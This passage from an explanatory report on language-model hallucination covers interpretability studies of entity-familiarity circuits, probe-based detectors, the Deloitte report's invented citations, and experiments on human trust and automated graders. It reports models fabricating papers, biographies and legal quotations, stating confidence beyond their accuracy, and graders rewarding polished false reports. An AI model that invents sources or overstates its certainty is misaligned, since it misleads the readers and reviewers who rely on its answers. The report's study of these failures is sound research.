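| Famous | +6 | 0 | −10 | −4 | Answers |
| Fairly familiar | +6 | 0 | −5 | 1 | Answers |

The third name gets only half as much suppression as the second, but that is enough. The sum does not depend on whether the model can recall the particular fact.

The researchers then activated Haiku's "known" features while it processed the question about Batkin, which made it name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave uncertain one-word replies such as "Hypothetical".

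Other results fitted less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### The paper Andrej Karpathy didn't write

When a user asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When the user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the study, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

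Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features that the researchers had found with Jordan. Karpathy's activated several, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers substantially suppressed those features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

The false answer is plausible because Haiku has information about Karpathy's field, so once it starts to answer, a well-known deep learning paper is a likely continuation. Haiku therefore wrongly credited the better-known researcher with a paper, while it gave an honest reply about the less-known one.

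How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of four models on questions about made-up subjects, covering 15 relations between a subject and a fact about it. Some relations are close to linear, meaning that roughly the same simple calculation turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. This may be because such a calculation produces a plausible result for any name, known or not.

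### Earlier evidence from Gemma and Llama

Before Anthropic's study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, described in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only for one group.

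The best features worked across all four categories and were in the middle layers. One of Gemma's "unknown" features responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and, for a Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active on songs released after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

To test cause and effect, the researchers asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown subjects. Boosting the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. Changing the weights so that no part of the model could produce that feature's activity made it decline much less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

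The researchers found these features in the base model, so post-training apparently connected an existing sign of familiarity to declining to answer. This fits Anthropic's account, in which the base version of Haiku made up an answer about which sport Batkin plays and the chat version did not.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that boosting the "unknown" feature weakened the model's attention to the name. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and a model uses it to fetch details associated with a name when recalling a fact. The feature therefore affected recall as well as the decision to answer.

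### Models that have the signal but answer anyway

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's name should have been unfamiliar to ChatGPT, so the story it invented about him doesn't fit the pattern in the Karpathy example. Nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT when it produced that answer, but newer experiments show how a model can invent facts about a person even when its activations mark the name as unfamiliar.

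Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, gave open models questions about 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 made-up ones. A small classifier read each model's activations just before the answer began and separated the real names from the made-up ones well. For the largest model in each of four families, its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen made-up one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the names' spelling reached 0.79, so part of the signal may come from how natural a name looks.

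Of those four models, only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The others, from the Qwen3, Bielik and PLLuM families, each gave 1,600 answers, even when the person did not exist. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), found the same gap in smaller Bielik models, which wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. How often Gemma declined depended on the type of subject as well as on familiarity. It declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for cities.

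Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity could control Gemma's behaviour, using 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Pushing the model's activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of well-known athletes it declined to describe from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut the share of obscure and invented athletes it declined to describe from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size never made it decline and often turned its output into nonsense. The familiar-name switch therefore exists in at least one 2026 model from a different company, although a model can evidently have the familiarity signal without it affecting whether the model declines.

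Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at that decision more broadly, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their questions included ones with no definite answer and ones whose supporting document they had removed, so the names in them could be perfectly familiar. Just before a model writes its first token, they compare two scores:

margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an admission of ignorance

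A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

The components that pushed towards an answer were mostly in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. This is almost the opposite of Haiku's default, but both findings can be right. Developers train their models differently, and a familiar name in an unanswerable question could switch off a default like Haiku's before any component detects that the evidence is missing.

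Tripling the output of the later components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer, from 30% to 20%, but increased the share of answerable questions that they declined, from 32% to 42%. Even multiplying the output by 1,000 didn't stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions.

### Detecting inventions as the model writes

If a model's activations contain a sign that it is about to invent something, software could warn the reader. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components they had identified and used it to determine whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. On two question sets it had not been trained on, it improved every model, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

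Most of the gain came from declining fewer answerable questions. The share wrongly declined fell from 32% to 12.7%. If the test sets had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is consistent with the published figures, the classifier would still have answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from about 30%. It made the models more useful but only slightly reduced the confident errors this report examines.

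Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for long answers. It looks for invented names, dates and citations, and scores each token as the model writes it. To create training data, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and marked which details in the models' answers had support. The simplest version of the detector, a linear probe, multiplies the activations h by learned weights w and turns the result into a probability:

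p = σ(w · h + b)

Here b is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows results on Llama 3.3 70B for a stronger version, which also makes small adjustments to the model itself. The comparison method, semantic entropy, generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Detector, AUROC | Errors caught with 10% false alarms |
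|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 65% |

The detector transferred well to medicine, and even to mathematics, where there are usually no invented names to find. Transfer from short answers to long ones was worse. A linear probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than one trained on long answers. This gap is a reason for caution about results like those in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), where probes scored at least 0.997 on one standard question-answering benchmark.

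A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. In a long answer with 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag nine of the 90 real ones. In a test with planted errors, the system that labelled the training data found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. When Obeso and colleagues used a detector to stop doubtful answers on SimpleQA, they lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced hallucinations meaningfully. They consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

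The detectors worked almost as well on text from other models, so they must pick up more than the writing model's own uncertainty. This is perhaps because a model can also detect a date that looks wrong in text it didn't write.

Other researchers have tried to trace hallucination to individual neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict hallucination across varied situations. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. For Gemma, a handful of neurons gave an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and only 0.63 on questions from web searches. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 behaved very much like others the method had not selected,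 so the choice was partly arbitrary.

Suppressing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. The grading counted every refusal as wrong, so it could not show whether some invented answers had become honest refusals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also reports that probes could detect hallucinations but steering the activations failed to correct them. This is unsurprising when the model lacks the fact, because changing a sign of uncertainty can stop the model from answering but can't supply the right answer.

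### What the interventions prove

Changing the "known" features changed Haiku's answer, so these features can affect whether Haiku declines. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a feature that was merely active whenever Haiku declined could be a side effect.

Showing that these features normally determine the decision is harder. Strongly changing a feature's activity can have effects that its ordinary activity would not. Brzezinka's result has the same problem, because the experiment shifted Gemma's activations throughout the answer. It also derived its measure of familiarity from the same athletes it tested. The Karpathy experiment is more convincing because it suppressed features that were already active during a real mistake, but it covers only one question, and the suppression had to be substantial.

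The graphs also cover only part of the computation. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the second network reconstructed Haiku's activity with an error of 21.7%. In some graphs, the whole mechanism is in the part left unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes.

Two other gaps affect this circuit. Attribution graphs take the model's attention as given, although Ferrando and colleagues found that familiarity works partly through attention. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In the Jordan question, the important event is that the "can't answer" features stay inactive, and the researchers found this only by comparing Jordan with Batkin. Without such a pair of prompts, a circuit would be easier to miss.

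Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds attribution graphs for open models, so researchers outside Anthropic can look for the circuit in those models. The experiments on newer models described here also used open models, the largest with 35 billion weights. They make it likely that signs of familiarity are common, but they don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon decides when to answer. Lindsey and colleagues expect that more advanced models may have better ways of representing what they know.

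### Errors that familiarity cannot explain

A model can give outdated facts even about people whose names it recognises. Pope Francis was among the most familiar people in any model's training text, so a circuit like Haiku's would probably have allowed the answer that he was still pope. Familiarity also doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 attributed Jerry's lie detector test to George, since both characters are well known and the model could name the right one when asked directly. The *Bielik* study similarly found that the sign of familiarity poorly predicted whether an answer about a known name was correct.

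The circuit also has no obvious role when an assistant copies a mistake from a bad source, because the wrong answer is already in the model's input. A separate cause has been proposed for cases where a user's stored history distorts a factual answer.

Faulty inferences are even less closely related to this mechanism. Kosmos had accurate measurements of the fats in mouse membranes but drew too strong a conclusion from them. The error didn't involve an unknown name or a missing fact. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their detector, which can miss a false relationship between two real things. Its success in mathematics suggests that activations may contain some broader sign of error, but solving a mathematics problem is very different from judging whether a one-percentage-point difference in membrane fats is meaningful.

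## Why readers and reviewers miss the errors: the Deloitte report and experiments on trust

In August 2025, an Australian government department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited nonexistent books and included an invented court quotation. Staff at both organisations had reviewed the text without catching these errors, which an outside academic later reported. Experiments suggest that such errors get through partly because people trust an AI answer more when it is long and sounds sure, even when the extra length doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some automated graders also give high marks to polished reports with serious faults.

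### What the Deloitte report invented

Deloitte had spent six months reviewing the system behind automated decisions to cancel welfare payments, for about A$440,000. The department published the final report on 14 August, according to Region, a news site. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. He then alerted the media, as Newsday (2025) reports.

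The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released two enquiries from an Australian Financial Review journalist, who sent it a list of errors on 22 August and another on 27 August. The second enquiry concerned *Amato*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

| What the report cited | What the enquiries pointed out |
|---|---|
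| Two 2021 books on the rule of law by Lisa Burton Crawford | Crawford confirmed that neither exists |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from social security | It does not appear to exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney, in support of modular software design | The article has a different title and argues against excessive conditions on welfare |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the *Amato* orders | The orders contain no such quotation and no such paragraphs |
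| A case number for *Amato* | It belongs to an unrelated migration case |

The false titles resembled those of Crawford's real work, which included blog posts and a 2017 book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Someone who knew her work only roughly could easily have believed that the two invented books existed.

### How the errors got through review

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had approved one AI tool, for analysing the welfare system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own assistant, MyAssist, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used these tools to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete the draft citations in line with a style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some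 errors but missed others. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The second job probably made the errors harder to see. A half-finished citation shows that someone still has to look up the source. Once the tool had added a publisher, a year and page numbers in the correct style, a reviewer checking the style would have found nothing wrong. Deloitte had given the tool its complete source list, so a better check would have been to compare the finished citations with that list, which would have revealed any title that was not on it.

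The department also had a chance to catch the errors. A second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" in the draft on 1 July. Nine of the issues concerned broken links, of which six contained a stray space and three led to missing pages. But the citations to the invented books and to Adams's article had no links, so neither this check nor an automated link checker could have caught them.

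After the press enquiries, someone checked the references one by one and found many more problems, including nonexistent sections of an Act, two authors with their first names mixed up, and several papers that the checker could not find. The results are in the same documents. The checking was inconsistent, though. The report repeatedly cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017 when it was number 2. The checker flagged this mistake twice but marked a third citation containing it as accurate.

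### The refund and the recommendations

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never said that AI caused them. It also noted that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and it demanded a refund of the last instalment of the fee. Deloitte repaid that instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the total fee. In December 2025, the government was still reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

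A corrected version came out on 3 October. Its methodology section now disclosed the approved tool for analysing code, but Deloitte's summary of the changes doesn't mention disclosing the tools that had caused the errors. The corrected version also needed correcting, and the department replaced it in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

Deloitte says the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department continued to act on them. Deloitte's claim is plausible for the main finding, that nobody could be sure the system's automated decisions were valid, because the review drew on the system's code and staff interviews as well as published research.

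It is harder to accept for points that depended on the research. Deloitte suggested replacing Adams's nonexistent article about social security with one about the office of Australia's information commissioner, and one of Crawford's books with a chapter she had co-written on law and machines. Both replacements exist, but Deloitte chose them after writing the conclusions they were meant to support. An AI agent that swaps an invented link for a working one on the same subject creates the same problem.

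### Measuring how much people trust an answer

The Deloitte documents do not record what the reviewers thought as they read, so we can't learn from them why the citations seemed convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured trust directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2025.

The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple choice, on subjects such as physics and history, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The others were trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them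 right.

Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured from its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

The table compares the models' internal confidence with people's estimates. A lower calibration error and a higher AUROC are better. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

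| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
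| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were much better at this, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had. On the multiple-choice questions, people were far too confident overall. The gap in calibration was much smaller on the trivia questions, partly because the model itself was underconfident there.

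### The effects of length and wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Each one began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some contained only that statement, at about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had a median of 64 to 115.

People trusted the short explanations more than the bare statements, and the long ones most. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, which is no real difference. As expected, the wording also strongly affected trust, which was lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure".

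That suggests making the wording follow the model's internal confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording and the confidence happened to match, which produced the improved figures in the table. No participant used an assistant that worked this way throughout. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results from the same ratings, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.694 with the chosen cut-offs and 0.649 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

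Knowing when to doubt an answer did not help people find the right one. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' answers more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better.

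People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. Expertise may still help, because expecting to get more than half of a quiz right is very different from knowing a field as well as Rudge knows welfare law.

### Whether newer models give better signals

These experiments used models that are now old, and the closest 2026 studies measure models' stated confidence rather than readers' trust. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. Their confidence fell less than their accuracy as the questions got harder, so they were most overconfident on difficult questions, where readers most need a warning.

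An average can hide whether a model's confidence helps show if a particular answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six frontier models judge an author's age, examined each model's confidence separately. For five of the six, stated confidence either gave no useful sign of whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence varied widely between models, so a stated 90% mostly reflected which model had answered. Judging an author's age is an unusual task, and confidence may be more informative on ordinary factual questions.

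Neither study shows that people still trust AI answers as much as Steyvers's participants did, and readers may have become more careful since. Even if they have, asking a model how sure it is would not reliably solve the problem.

### Fluency, detail and citations

The Steyvers experiments show that length and confident wording increase trust, but not exactly why length matters. The longer explanations also contained more detail, and the experiments did not separate the two. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read quickly and used length as a rough sign of quality. This often works with people, because someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, but a model can write 100 words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

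The effect of fluency is more of a conjecture. The experiments could not test it because all the explanations were fluent. Readers plausibly take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, and a model's fluent prose removes that sign. Testing this would require showing readers the same claims in fluent and clumsy versions.

The experiments did not include citations either. A footnote to pages 47–9 of a book implies that the writer opened it at those pages. The Deloitte case fits the idea that such details discourage checking, but the reviewers may instead have been short of time. The department had planned only three days for feedback, corrections and delivery of the final report.

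Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why models write more confidently than their probabilities justify. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models may learn to write persuasively. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the explanation that best follows is one that supports that answer.

### Automated graders and polished reports

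Developers often use language models to grade research reports, because a person may need hours to check one. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon, tested whether such graders notice serious faults in well-written reports. They compared the graders of an existing benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, with their own system, DREAM, which can search the web while it grades.

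The researchers made three kinds of faulty material. For 20 questions about subjects that change over time, an agent wrote one report with information current to December 2025, one with nothing newer than January 2025, and one with nothing newer than January 2024. For another ten questions, it used the same sources to write a sound report and a version with planted flaws, such as circular arguments and selective evidence. Finally, they paired 15 true claims with 15 false ones and gave each false claim a real web page that supported it.

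| Test | Existing graders | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Current report | 50.0 for comprehensiveness | 79.4 for key facts |
| Report limited to January 2025 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Report limited to January 2024 | 44.8 | 22.3 |
| Flawed reasoning | Score fell by about 9% | Score fell by about 40% |
| False claims with matching citations | Stayed near 100%, even when every claim was false | Fell almost in step with the share of false claims |

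Of three reports answering a question about the current pope, two used only information from before Pope Francis's death. The existing grader gave the most outdated report the highest score for comprehensiveness, 55.8 against 48.3 for the current one. DREAM gave the current report 64 and both older ones zero.

The difference comes from how each system chooses what to check. For a question about the deadline for selling TikTok's American business, the existing grader checked whether the report gave a deadline, so an old report could pass with an outdated one. DREAM searched the web before writing a list of yes-or-no questions, including whether the report gave the current deadline of 23 January 2026.

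To check facts, DREAM searches with neutral questions. For a claim that inflation has dropped to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a search for the 2% figure would mostly find pages that repeat it. It then looks separately for passages that support the claim and passages that contradict it. For example, it caught a claim that 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal, which cited a 2019 study. A grader that opened only that study would have approved the claim, but more recent data put the share below 1%.

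The tests are small, and the team that built DREAM designed them. Several of the false claims were famous myths that are easy to refute with a web search, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, but reports contain many claims that nobody has written about elsewhere.

DREAM's scoring has a weakness with exactly those claims:

factuality = (supported + ½ × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

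The formula leaves out claims that DREAM cannot verify. Suppose it checks 30 claims and finds 12 supported, two partly supported, two contradicted and 14 unverifiable. The score is 13/16, or 81%, although DREAM has confirmed fewer than half of the claims. An invented book could be counted as unverifiable, because people rarely publish pages stating that a book does not exist. DREAM's separate citation score would drop if a cited page did not support a claim, but Deloitte's invented books had no page to check.

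### Which check finds which error

Readers have several ways to check an AI answer, and each one finds different errors.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the sources | Invented references, misquotations, claims the source does not support | Sources that are wrong or outdated, weak conclusions from accurate facts, missing evidence |
| Asking an expert | Misused sources, weak conclusions, important omissions | Private facts about a person, small errors in a plausible citation |
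| Asking the person described | False biography, invented works or views, wrong guesses about character | Errors about anything else |
| Asking a second model with search | Outdated facts, contradictions with other sources, well-known myths | Facts with no public record, mistakes both models share |

Opening the sources would have exposed most of the errors in the Deloitte report, and the audits of research agents show that sources need to be read even when the links work. Nobody can open every source, so it is best to check those behind the claims that the conclusion depends on. Opening the sources would not have helped with Kosmos's claim about mouse membranes, which took a biologist to reject.

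Experts can also notice that something is wrong before they open any of the cited sources. Rudge knew his colleagues' work, so he had a reason to doubt titles that looked normal to other readers. But an expert's time is expensive, and expertise in one field may not help much in another. A software engineer could have judged Deloitte's analysis of the code without noticing the invented law books.

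The person described can often check a claim fastest. Crawford knew without looking it up that she had not written the two books attributed to her. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could reject the murder story immediately, and only the bakery owner in the invented briefing knew whether she valued predictable costs. A person's denial is less reliable when the claim is damaging, because they have a reason to deny it even if it is true.

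A second model is the cheapest check and can cover every sentence. It works better without the first model's answer and with a neutral question, as in DREAM's searches. For example, "What is the current deadline?" is better than "Is the deadline 19 January?"

Asking the same model to review its own work is a weaker check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and up to 60% when it appeared as their own. Repeating a question, as Fowler did with his heart grades, reveals a problem only if the answers change.

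Even a different model may not be an independent check. Suppose a report contains 20 false claims and each of two models misses 30% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about two false claims will get past both. But if both models rely on the same misleading web pages, both will miss the same six, and their agreement will make those claims look better supported than they are.
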